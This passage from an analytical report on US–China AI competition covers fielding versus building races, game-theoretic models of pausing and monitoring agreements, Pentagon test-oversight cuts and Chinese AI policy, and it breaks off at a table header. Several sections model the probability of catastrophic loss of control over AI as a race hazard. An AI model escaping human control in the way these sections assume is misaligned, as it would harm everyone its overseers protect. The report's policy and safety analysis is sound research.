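States may also want to win more than firms do. A lab that loses in Gan's model still has a business, whereas a state that comes second may fear for its independence. If the prize makes up three quarters of what is at stake instead of half, Gan's labs put all their compute except the safety share into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 81 percent. But a government also has more reason to be careful, though this makes a difference only if its leaders believe the danger is real. It should count the lives of its citizens, while a lab in the model counts only the loss of its own value.

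A rival state also limits how much time safety researchers have. Gan considers a rule that holds the danger to roughly 1 percent a month. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would pose about 57 times the danger allowed. Even if the lab devoted all its compute to safety research, it would need more than 17 months to learn enough to meet the limit. Gan allows 30 months for all of development, 12 more than it would take at full speed, because the AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader that had stopped.

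Some of that time has to go to building, so a lab could first spend up to a year on safety research alone. By then it would have enough chips to repeat the full-speed development and still have many left for more safety research. Gan calculates that this would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent, even if safety research were somewhat less productive than in the baseline. Customers would receive 13 percent fewer services over five years. A state that expected its rival to catch up in six months would be much less willing to try this.

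States can also go to war, a risk that Gan's hazard formula leaves out. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* lists war as one of three dangers, along with being overtaken and losing control of AI. Officials can count planes and missiles, but they have no reliable way to measure an AI system's strength, so two states might both expect to win. One side might also enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised its systems.

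Both kinds of race make war more likely. Fielding AI in command systems leaves leaders less time to decide, and a state that is losing ground might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system set a precedent for automating that decision. A race to build adds the fear that the rival's next model will make today's nuclear deterrent useless. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes Fearon's reply that countermeasures could defeat attempts to disable the deterrent, even by a superintelligence. But the fear alone could make a state quick to fire in a crisis.

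The danger of war also complicates the case for slowing down. If two states remain close rivals for 69 months instead of 18, there is more time for a crisis to turn into a war. Safety research does not reduce that danger unless it also reassures the other side.

### Tests in one race, time to learn in the other

A race to field mainly pushes states to cut back on testing particular systems, because each test delays something the state could use today, and the state can see what it loses by waiting. A race to build pushes states to cut back on safety research instead, because that research competes with capability research for chips and skilled people. A race to build also gives researchers less time to study one model before they have to deal with a stronger one. Tests matter in this race too, but a lab can't test a model for dangers that nobody has yet learned to recognize.

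Gan's formulas allow a rough comparison of the two dangers. If a lab stopped at the model it had at the start of the 18 months and used it forever, the total chance of losing control would be about 3 percent with the usual safety research. If careless fielding made the state hazard ten times as high, the chance would be about 24 percent. In the scenario, building the next generation at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of losing control.

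On these inputs, a race to build is much riskier than a race to field. The comparison assumes that danger rises steeply with capability, and it counts only a permanent loss of control. It leaves out strikes on the wrong targets, escaped cyberweapons and accidental wars, all of which a race to field could cause with existing models. These failures are probably the more likely harm over the next year or two. The case for fearing a race to build more than a race to field is that its worst outcome would be permanent, and that the danger could rise sharply within a few months.

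Each race can also make the other safer or more dangerous. Fielding that takes chips from capability research delays the next generation, which gives safety researchers time if the delay comes early. But if a state takes the chips from safety research instead and keeps building at full speed, it faces the dangers of both races. Although it can still withdraw an untested targeting system next month and test it then, it cannot get back the months of safety research it gave up before training a model that it doesn't know how to control.

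## How have people and states behaved under this pressure?

The models show what a state should do if it calculates its interests correctly. People under pressure may not calculate at all, and governments often act for reasons that have little to do with their rivals. Evidence of how they actually behave comes from a game between strangers and from what the two states have ordered, bought and cut.

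### A race between strangers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival played Safe and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival played Unsafe. The game lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the players did not know when it would end.

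The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them. Winners and tied players, but not losers, could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60, and that people who disliked gambling would play Safe more often. Neither prediction held. (They added the 10 percent group later.)

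The rules may explain why the size of the risk made so little difference. The table shows what a player could expect to earn over nine rounds against a rival who always played Safe.

| Unsafe rounds out of nine | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| One | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| All nine | 109 | 49 | 12 |

A single Unsafe round wins the race by half a step and carries only a ninth of the maximum risk. Playing one is therefore well worth the risk in every group, and whether the maximum is 60 or 90 percent matters much only to a player who plays many Unsafe rounds.

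The researchers then looked for patterns they had not predicted in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The clearest pattern was that players responded to their rival's last move. For a player who was level with their rival and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe, which would raise an even chance to about 65 percent.

The evidence for the result in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, those who were further behind chose Unsafe more often, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Among players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates suggest a slight opposite effect, with those further ahead choosing Unsafe more often.

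None of this shows that competition made people reckless, because there was no comparison group of players without a rival. The researchers also warn that a player's choices depend on the whole history of the game, so the link between those choices and the rival's last move may not be causal.

States differ from these players in three important ways. A player saw exactly what the rival had just done, while a government can rarely tell whether a rival has skipped a test. The game had no shared disaster, because each player's setback hurt only that player. Choosing Unsafe brought both quick points and faster progress, whereas a state that fields more of its AI may have to build the next generation more slowly. The experiment is mainly a reason to expect that officials who see a rival cutting corners will want to do the same, even if the danger to themselves is large.

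### Orders to field faster

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the US military to become an "AI-first" force. Hegseth's strategy memo for the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, describes military AI as a race that the faster side wins. "The risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment," it states. (Alignment is how reliably a model pursues the goals that people intend it to have.)

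The memo requires AI companies to be able to get their latest models to the armed forces within 30 days of public release, and the Pentagon must make this a primary criterion when it buys models. Hegseth orders officials to remove "blockers" to rapid fielding in areas including test and evaluation, contracting, hiring and security approvals. A Barrier Removal Board meets every month and can waive any requirement that isn't in law. The Pentagon will measure speed, use and effect on missions, but the memo doesn't require it to measure accidents or errors.

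A ten-week safety test can finish within 30 days of public release only if it starts before the release. The memo also claims that the United States is ahead of its adversaries in putting AI to military use. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader uses its lead to take precautions, but Hegseth wants to use the US lead to go even faster.

Nearly all of the memo is about fielding current AI. The Pentagon relies on private companies, and the hundreds of billions of dollars they are investing, to build the next generation. Faster military fielding therefore diverts few resources from that work, at least while the armed forces use as few chips as they do now.

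The war with Iran soon showed how much the military depended on a model it had already fielded. *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (Singh, 2026) recounts how Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, Hegseth ordered officials to label the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. The military still kept using Claude to propose targets in Iran. According to a Washington Post report that Singh cites, the administration was ready to force Anthropic to keep providing access until the government had a replacement.

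The Claude episode suggests that once commanders rely on a fielded system, it is hard to withdraw it for testing, even when the president has ordered its removal. This is one case, and it happened during a war, but that is also when a faulty targeting system would do the most harm.

It is harder to tell how much AI the Pentagon has fielded outside the war. *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026) reports that, by the department's own count, GenAI.mil, its portal for commercial models, grew from 80,000 users in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026. But staff use these tools for tasks such as writing the reports that Congress requires (Fortune, 2026), which saves time but does not strengthen the military against China.

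The more ambitious projects are behind schedule. Hegseth's memo set up seven "pace-setting" projects, including drone swarms and AI agents for battle management, and called for first demonstrations within six months. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that the Pentagon missed this deadline and has not explained where the projects stand. A rival that relied on the memo alone would overestimate what the United States had fielded, and might then try to match capabilities it did not yet have.

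### Fewer people to check the tests

The Pentagon started cutting its test oversight well before the AI memo. In May 2025, Hegseth shrank the office that oversees realistic trials of major weapons. In the memo ordering the cuts, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he argued that some of the office's work was redundant and got in the way of fielding the best systems quickly. He expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025).

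*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the results of the cuts. Its figures add up to 89 authorized civilian posts at the testing office in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026, so the Pentagon restored about a quarter of the posts it had cut. The number of weapon programs the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle and, for some programs, without the expertise they needed.

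These numbers measure only oversight. The armed services run most trials themselves, and a service can test a weapon well without being overseen. But it then has more chance to avoid a test that might delay a program it favors. A letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026) quotes GAO's concern that the services may be using fast-track programs to avoid such tests. In February 2026, the test office oversaw only 15 of about 110 programs on one such track. The letter's two signers are Democrats who want the cuts reversed, but the evidence they quote comes from GAO.

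The office has also taken all its public reports off its website (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). This stops rivals from reading which American weapons failed their trials. But it also hides those failures from voters and removes one of the few ways the United States could show China that it tests what it fields.

GAO audited AI in particular in *Artificial Intelligence* (October 14, 2026). The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February. Its Responsible AI program, meant to keep them safe and trustworthy, had by then filled only three of its ten authorized posts, according to Oliverio (2026), *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to the auditors quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible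 AI* (2026).

GAO also surveyed ten parts of the military about one AI system each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after fielding, and four had not identified any operational risks. GAO notes that ten systems are too few to represent 378.

The race memo came too late to have caused all this. The council stopped meeting before Trump took office, and GAO finished its survey in August 2025, five months before the memo. Officials told GAO that other work had taken priority, including a toolkit for generative AI. This is a small example of fielding and safety work competing for the same people, and it happened without any order to skip tests.

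### The June orders

In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed the military and intelligence agencies to adopt the most advanced models "without delay". It also required AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing them.

Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum names no office to assure that AI is safe and provides no money for that work. The first objection is too strong, because the memorandum makes the defense secretary, the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the director of national intelligence responsible for the test methods. The second is fair, because a planned range for testing AI depends on Congress for funds. An office with seven of its ten posts empty can also make little use of a test method.

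Three days earlier, Trump had signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order about unreleased AI models. Officials use a secret set of tests to decide which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to count as "covered", and the head of the NSA makes the final decision. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. BGR (2026), a Washington consultancy, notes that a draft from May had allowed 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14.

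The arrangement is voluntary, like the White House Accord that followed in September. The order expressly bars interpreting it as a licensing requirement, in a clause the law firm Taft quotes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

A month is about a sixth of the American lead over China, which is a modest delay for checking whether a model can break into power grids. The government benefits even if the check finds nothing, because defenders can start repairing the flaws the model finds before attackers have the model.

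The two time limits could also work together. The Pentagon could test a model for a month before its release and a month after, and still meet Hegseth's deadline. But the order is about cyber abilities, so its checks won't show whether a model will mistake a school for a barracks unless the military also uses that access to run its own tests.

### China's plans for using AI

China's government has made spreading AI through the economy a national goal. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" plan, which covers science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. The plan aims for more than 70 percent adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. It does not explain how to measure adoption, so local officials will be tempted to count generously. The plan also calls for better models and more computing power, so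 Beijing intends to build the next generation of AI as well as field the current one.

China's armed forces have similar ambitions. The country's 2019 defense white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon and warned that the Chinese military still lagged far behind the world's leading forces. Public evidence on what it has fielded since then is patchy. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy examined 343 Chinese military contracts for AI equipment from 2020. The buyers wanted it for uses such as autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis and predicting equipment failures, much as the US Army does. The contracts predate today's language models and don't show whether the systems work.

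In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) reviewed dozens of articles by Chinese defense experts and found them worried about poor data, weak networks and the difficulty of testing AI. If they are right, China's military, like the Pentagon, can obtain a good model much more easily than it can build an organization able to use it. There is no Chinese equivalent of the GAO audits to check this against, so comparing the two militaries makes the one that hides more of its failures look better.

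China's testing rules for civilian AI are stricter than America's. Since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public has had to carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm if the service could influence public opinion. A 2024 technical standard describes how to test such a model. In one test, the developer asks the model questions it should refuse to answer, and it has to refuse at least 95 percent of them.

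But these tests mostly cover what a model says, including any challenge to the political system. The 2023 rules also exempt companies and research institutes that use a model without offering it to the public, so a Chinese lab can train a dangerous model and use it internally without putting it through the tests. The government has kept the tests that protect itself, as the analysis of testing would predict, because China's leaders see political speech as a very serious harm.

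### Whether China fields AI by choice or for lack of chips

American export controls have limited China's access to the most advanced AI chips since October 2022. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. China may therefore emphasize fielding current AI because it lacks the chips, rather than the money, to build at the same scale as the United States.

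In the simplest models, the best split between fielding current AI and building the next generation depends on how much weight a state gives the future, not on how many chips it has. A shortage of chips therefore doesn't favor fielding, even in a two-period contest against a rival with ten times as many.

A chip shortage could still matter in two ways. First, building a competitive model may take some minimum number of chips, and a state with fewer should use them all for fielding. China is above that level, because its best models are only about six months behind the American ones. Second, Chinese leaders may expect the shortage to get worse and conclude that they will win little of the later prize. They would then give the future less weight, which would raise the share of chips they should use for fielding.

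The timing of China's policy suggests that Beijing promoted the use of AI by choice rather than because of the chip controls. In 2015 it launched "Internet Plus", a plan to spread the internet through traditional industries. Its 2017 national AI plan combined research goals with goals for using AI in factories, cities and the military. Both plans came years before the chip controls. Kyle Chan's testimony that policymakers care more about spreading AI than about artificial general intelligence fits this history.

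The labs' accounts also count against the idea that a shortage of chips leads to fielding current AI instead of building the next generation. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that were short of chips, put a much larger share of their 2025 compute into research and development than OpenAI did, and limited the compute they used to serve customers. These are only two companies, and larger Chinese companies that serve hundreds of millions of people probably divide their chips very differently.

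China's government most likely chose to emphasize using AI and would have done so even with plenty of chips, while the shortage affects how companies carry this out. A large, lasting increase in China's chip supply would be a good test. If the government kept its adoption targets and put most of the new chips into running existing models, that would support this explanation. If most of them went into much larger training runs, the shortage had been holding back the development of new models.

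### Responding to the rival, or to problems at home

There is little public evidence that the United States has moved resources from building to fielding in order to match China. Hegseth's memo refers to adversaries but names no country or foreign system, at least outside its classified annex. Singh argues that the memo treats the arms race as a settled fact without making a case for it. The June memorandum says that competitors were deploying military AI while earlier administrations held the United States back, but it doesn't name those competitors either.

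Both documents measure progress against the AI available to the American public. Hegseth wants soldiers to have new models within 30 days of the public getting them, and the June memorandum aims to close the gap between what the public and national security staff can use. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) links the memorandum to the White House's view of how fast its own agencies are moving. Even if China had no AI, an official who wanted the same tools at work as at home would ask for these rules.

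There is evidence of other domestic motives. Hegseth defended the test office cuts partly as a way to save money. The AI memo attacks diversity programs and "utopian idealism", and demands contracts that allow any lawful use, a point of dispute with American companies. According to Fortune, Pentagon officials present their use of AI as a victory over bureaucracy.

The largest known American use of AI in combat was against Iran, which is not in the race, and this complicates the choice between these two explanations. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that smaller wars like this one can speed up competition between great powers because they show what AI can do in battle and spread that knowledge. They also think such wars may push armies to field less trustworthy systems, but they call this effect highly conditional because commanders also want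 weapons that behave predictably.

China's civilian and military motives seem to differ. AI Plus is mainly an economic plan, with goals such as higher productivity and better public services that Beijing would want even without a rival. The 2019 defense white paper, however, accuses the United States of pursuing "absolute military superiority" and warns of a growing technological gap. This reads like a state responding to a rival, though militaries everywhere describe threats this way when they want larger budgets.

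Chinese experts follow what the United States is doing. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) appeared 19 days after the June memorandum and describes it as an instruction to speed up military adoption. Knowing about the order is a first step toward matching it, but doesn't show that China has done so.

Contracts, unlike official speeches, could show whether China's military purchases are a response to American fielding or the result of domestic plans. If China is responding to American fielding, its military should have sought many more targeting systems in the months after the Iran campaign, while its orders for logistics and maintenance software grew no faster than before. If domestic plans drive its purchases, demand for both kinds of system should have grown together. A researcher could check this with the kind of procurement records that Fedasiuk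 and colleagues used, unless the military has since stopped publishing them.

The most telling evidence of US motives would be where the resources for fielding AI come from. If the government were trying to match a rival, it would take chips or engineers away from building the next generation, or ask its labs to. If it were mainly impatient with its own bureaucracy, it would speed up fielding and leave building alone, which is what the public record shows so far. It would also help to see how the United States responded if China visibly slowed down, but neither country has done so. Even full access to government files may not settle the question, since historians still disagree about why Britain built *Dreadnought*.

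If the United States is rushing mostly to save money and cut red tape, Chinese restraint would do little to slow it down, but Congress could restore the test office's staff without China's cooperation. Fear of falling behind seems to matter more to the Chinese military, so American restraint might have more effect there.

### What labs plan to do when a rival releases first

The leading labs have written rules for this situation, which makes their intentions clearer than a government's. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI reserves the right to relax its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the danger had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. It also promises to relax the requirements only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe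 harm, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Anthropic's policy had a similar clause in 2025. If a competitor passed a dangerous level of capability without adequate safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that this would add little to the total risk. It would have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

This is the reasoning behind Tan's "suicide region", and it is sound only if the rival's release has created most of the danger. A second unsafe model may add much more risk, for example if it is more capable than the first or if millions more people use it.

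The clauses also resemble what the players did in the experiment, but the labs have set conditions that the players did not have. The most useful is OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the developer it is responding to. If two labs both keep that promise, a careless release by one can still lead the other to lower its standards toward the first lab's, but neither can use the other's response to justify going lower still. A lab that only has to argue that it is adding little risk faces no such limit, because each new release makes the risk added by the next one look smaller.

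## Can two states agree to slow fielding, building or both?

The labs' clauses apply after a rival has cut corners. Two states could instead agree beforehand not to cut corners. Whether they would keep the agreement depends first on what each would do if it were certain the other was holding back.

### When holding back is the best response

Two papers from the research organization RAND start from a prisoner's dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries choosing between developing AGI at a normal pace and speeding up by doing less to reduce its risks. If the benefit of being first outweighs the added danger, both tend to speed up. If the danger outweighs the benefit, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. In the model, exactly one country will develop AGI, so an agreement can make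 AGI safer but cannot prevent it.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) begins with a harsher game, in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but sabotage each other instead. Repeating the game makes the rivalry worse, as do "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a preemptive strike. Cooperation can become possible once Root adds dangers that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misaligned AI.

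Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a *trust dilemma*, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A state that puts the chance of its rival holding back at *p* expects 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing. Holding back has the higher expected payoff when *p* is above one ninth, about 11 percent, so even poor inspections might give a state enough confidence to hold back.

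The disagreement is about what a state gets if it races alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing alone gives a state its best outcome. Katzke and Futerman think the outcome would be bad, because an AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy the state that built it. They also think a rival might attack before the AI was finished, and that the few people controlling the finished AI could end democracy at home.

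Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) show in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* how one model can produce either game. In the model's harshest version, winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 0, and a loss of control lowers both states' payoffs by *C*. A state that races is faster but has a 15 percent chance of losing control if it wins. A state that pauses to make its AI safe avoids that danger and may still finish first. The table, calculated from the paper's formulas, gives one state's payoffs when the two are equally capable.

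| Cost of losing control (*C*) | Both pause | It races alone | It pauses alone | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 | Do what the rival does |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma. The second is a trust dilemma, which exists for any *C* between about 1.6 and 8.9. Trust is harder to establish here than in Katzke and Futerman's example. When *C* is 3, a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is more than 48 percent likely to pause.

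The 15 percent figure may also understate the temptation to cheat. A state could cut fewer corners, accept a 5 percent risk, and still gain some speed. By the same formulas, this milder cheating benefits the state until *C* reaches 2.9. An agreement that both states would keep if the only alternative were an all-out race may therefore fail because each is tempted to cheat a little.

Another problem arises when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both raced or both paused. When *C* is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses even if the laggard races, and the laggard races because cutting corners gives it a much better chance of winning. As the laggard, China may need more persuading to pause than the United States, at least if both take the danger equally seriously.

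Leaders act on what they believe *C* to be. Roussel and colleagues see signs that leaders' estimates of it are rising, including the 2023 declaration on catastrophic AI risks, which 28 countries signed. But Hegseth says in his 2026 memo that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, which is how a state in the first row would reason.

All four papers are about building. Fielding today's AI is more likely than building the next generation to be a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that fields alone gains an advantage, and the accidents it risks are much smaller than a permanent loss of control. If it is, an agreement on fielding would need a way to punish cheating, while an agreement on building might only need each state to convince the other that it has stopped.

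### Rivals that can watch each other

In the examples from Katzke and Futerman and from Roussel and colleagues, each state decides only once whether to race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can change their development speed at any time. A safety threshold rises steadily, but more slowly than a firm can advance at top speed. A disaster could end both firms' profits at any moment, but only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold.

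The *racing* strategy is to develop at top speed forever. Under the *pacing* strategy, a firm that is behind develops at top speed until it catches up. A firm that is ahead may go some way past the threshold, but then stops until the threshold or its rival reaches its level. Once both firms are level with the threshold, they advance as it rises. If they are tied too far above the threshold, they switch to racing.

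Let *g* be the speed of the threshold as a fraction of top speed. A firm's profits grow at a rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at a rate *β* with its rival's. In the simplest version, the hazard above the threshold is a constant, *λ*, and there are three regions:

- When *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not.
- When *λ* is between that level and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
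- When *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not.

In the low region, the extra profit from racing outweighs the danger, so the firms would not want a pacing agreement even if someone else enforced it. In the middle region, both would be better off pacing, but neither wants to slow down against a rival that will race regardless. In one of the paper's examples, a firm slightly ahead of such a rival races because it would earn less by pacing until the rival catches up, even though the difference is only 1.5 percent.

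Secrecy makes pacing harder. The table uses the paper's formulas with *g* = 1/2, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1. One unit of time is how long a firm at top speed needs to gain one unit of capability.

| Hazard above the threshold | Equilibria when progress is visible | Longest hidden lead time at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Racing | None |
| 0.6 | Racing or pacing | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | Racing or pacing | 0.27 |
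| 0.9 | Racing or pacing | 0.61 |
| 1.2 | Pacing | Any |

The more dangerous the technology, the longer the delay in detecting a firm's progress can be before pacing is no longer possible. But with any delay, mutual racing is also a possible outcome at every level of danger. The paper suggests that outside evaluators working inside the labs could shorten the delay.

Faster safety progress helps pacing but may not rule out racing. If the hazard were constant, a threshold that rose fast enough would rule it out. But if the hazard grows with distance above the threshold, faster safety progress reduces the danger of racing along with its benefit, because a racing firm stays closer to the threshold. With the values in the table, racing can last if the hazard rises by less than about 7.5 for each unit of distance. That limit falls only to about 4 as the speed of the threshold approaches top speed.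 Two rivals that expect each other to race may therefore keep racing even when safety research is going very well.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes instead that only advancing the frontier is dangerous, so a firm can use its existing technology safely, and that a firm that stops cannot restart. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither continues past a certain point. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and have no reason to go further alone.

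If the news arrives late, a firm that has stopped falls behind while its rival continues to endanger both. If the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, though there are also equilibria in which both stop. In the paper's numerical example, the equilibrium in which neither stops requires an average delay more than 15 times the average wait for a disaster in a race. The firms in the example are patient and value many years of safe profits, so they would stop even with fairly slow monitoring. When the news arrives quickly, they stop soon after they would have with perfect information.

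Faster monitoring can also backfire. Suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop at all. If news of whether the rival has stopped arrives slowly, both may still stop on an agreed date, because waiting for proof would take too long. If the average delay in that news falls below about 2.3 times the average wait for a disaster, each firm would rather wait for proof, so neither stops. Stopping first and relying on the other to follow becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.56 times the average wait for a disaster. States could avoid this problem by having inspectors in place before the agreed date.

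Both models are about firms, though they may also apply to the United States and China. Governments could lose more than profits in a disaster, but they can attack each other during a delay and restart a program they have stopped.

### How long a pause could last

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* models two states, starting with a case in which the leader stops on its own while a follower six months behind keeps going. Gan assumes that the follower takes 12 months to catch up, because most of its progress comes from copying the leader.

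If the follower's own research adds *a* points of capability a month, and leaks close a fraction *δ* of the gap *G*, it catches up in

months = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ*.

Suppose the gap is 30 points, the follower's research adds 1 point a month, and leaks close 13 percent of the remaining gap each month. The follower gains 4.9 points a month at first, but gains less as the gap shrinks because there is less to copy. Catching up therefore takes about 12 months, compared with about six at the initial rate.

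Suppose both states agree to pause capability research for 36 months. The gap stays the same, but both keep adding chips. A follower that secretly resumes work later in the pause has more compute, so it needs less time to catch up. After complying for 24 months, it needs only 5.74 months.

Gan asks whether monitoring can still deter such cheating. Before paying for monitoring, each state gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1 if both race. If one state cheats and its rival doesn't respond, the cheater gets 3.2. If the rival discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own research and both get 1. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches 32 percent. Each state will pay at most 1.5 for monitoring, the amount it gains by avoiding a race.

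| Month of the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Cost to each state of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 |

The cost reaches 1.5 in month 18.9, when the follower needs 6.89 months to catch up. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but neither state would agree to pay for it. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last through month 31.8. By then, so little of the pause would remain that a cheating follower could not catch up before the leader restarts. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not begin.

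These dates depend on several assumptions:

- Gan chose the payoffs and the price of monitoring for illustration.
- Inspectors never raise a false alarm, and both states learn of every finding.
- Compute doubles every six months throughout the pause.
- The follower always has 12 months to discover cheating by the leader. If that time also shrinks as compute grows, cooperation may end in month 12.4.
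- Being overtaken counts as a defeat, even though the leader in the scenario could restart on schedule and still finish first.

Under the third assumption, an agreement that also limited new chips would delay the end. The model does not estimate how much such a limit would cost or how well it would hold. Without that limit, compute that doubles every three months brings the end forward to month 10.9. A two-month delay between discovering the cheating and responding has the same effect.

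The baseline probably overstates how long an agreement between the United States and China would last. It assumes that the follower's own research moves only as fast as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would allow. China has had roughly a tenth of American AI computing infrastructure, which would give it about 32 percent of the American research pace if pace rises with the square root of compute. In Gan's variants where the follower's pace is 27 and 42 percent of the leader's, cooperation ends in months 8.0 and 2.5 respectively. On these assumptions, an agreement would last less than eight months unless monitoring became cheaper. Offering China more chips in return for joining would shorten it further.

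Whether the states can cooperate also depends on how dangerous a race would be. When Gan uses the scenario's 80 percent chance of catastrophe in a race, the leader would at first rather be overtaken than restart, so its threat to do so isn't credible. Cooperation becomes possible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less dangerous, and it ends in month 10.4. When the chance of catastrophe in a race is about 28 percent, a pause is worth so little that cooperation ends almost at once.

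A pause that held could be very valuable. In the scenario, a 24-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 7 percent if the first state to finish also removes the danger from the other's program. If the other's program instead remains dangerous until it is complete, the same pause lowers the chance only from 99 to 79 percent.

### What outsiders could check

Large training runs are the easiest activity to verify, because they need big data centers with thousands of chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research, including rewards for whistleblowers and AI programs that review a lab's code. Some of these methods have precedents. The United States has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another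 member state, though none has used this right.

Limits on training runs do not stop building altogether. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that models can keep improving through better data and algorithms even if no run exceeds a cap on compute. Stopping that would mean restricting research, which is much harder to monitor. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the innovations in two leading models required the equivalent of fewer than eight Nvidia H100 chips. Inspectors have no reliable way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips and become easier to detect.

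Running models is harder to check than training them. One of Scher's proposals would restrict chips to approved models, but inspectors would then know only which model was running, not what people were using it for. An approved coding model could be writing software for a bank or designing experiments for the next generation of AI. To tell the difference, inspectors would have to monitor what users ask and what the model answers, which would expose commercial and personal secrets.

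Military use is the hardest of the three. Katzke and Futerman draw on research showing that arms control works best when inspectors can tell military technology from civilian, and when the technology is not part of the wider economy and armed forces. General-purpose AI meets neither condition. A state might also refuse inspections because they would reveal how its forces work and where they are weak.

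| Activity | What inspectors could check | What they would probably miss |
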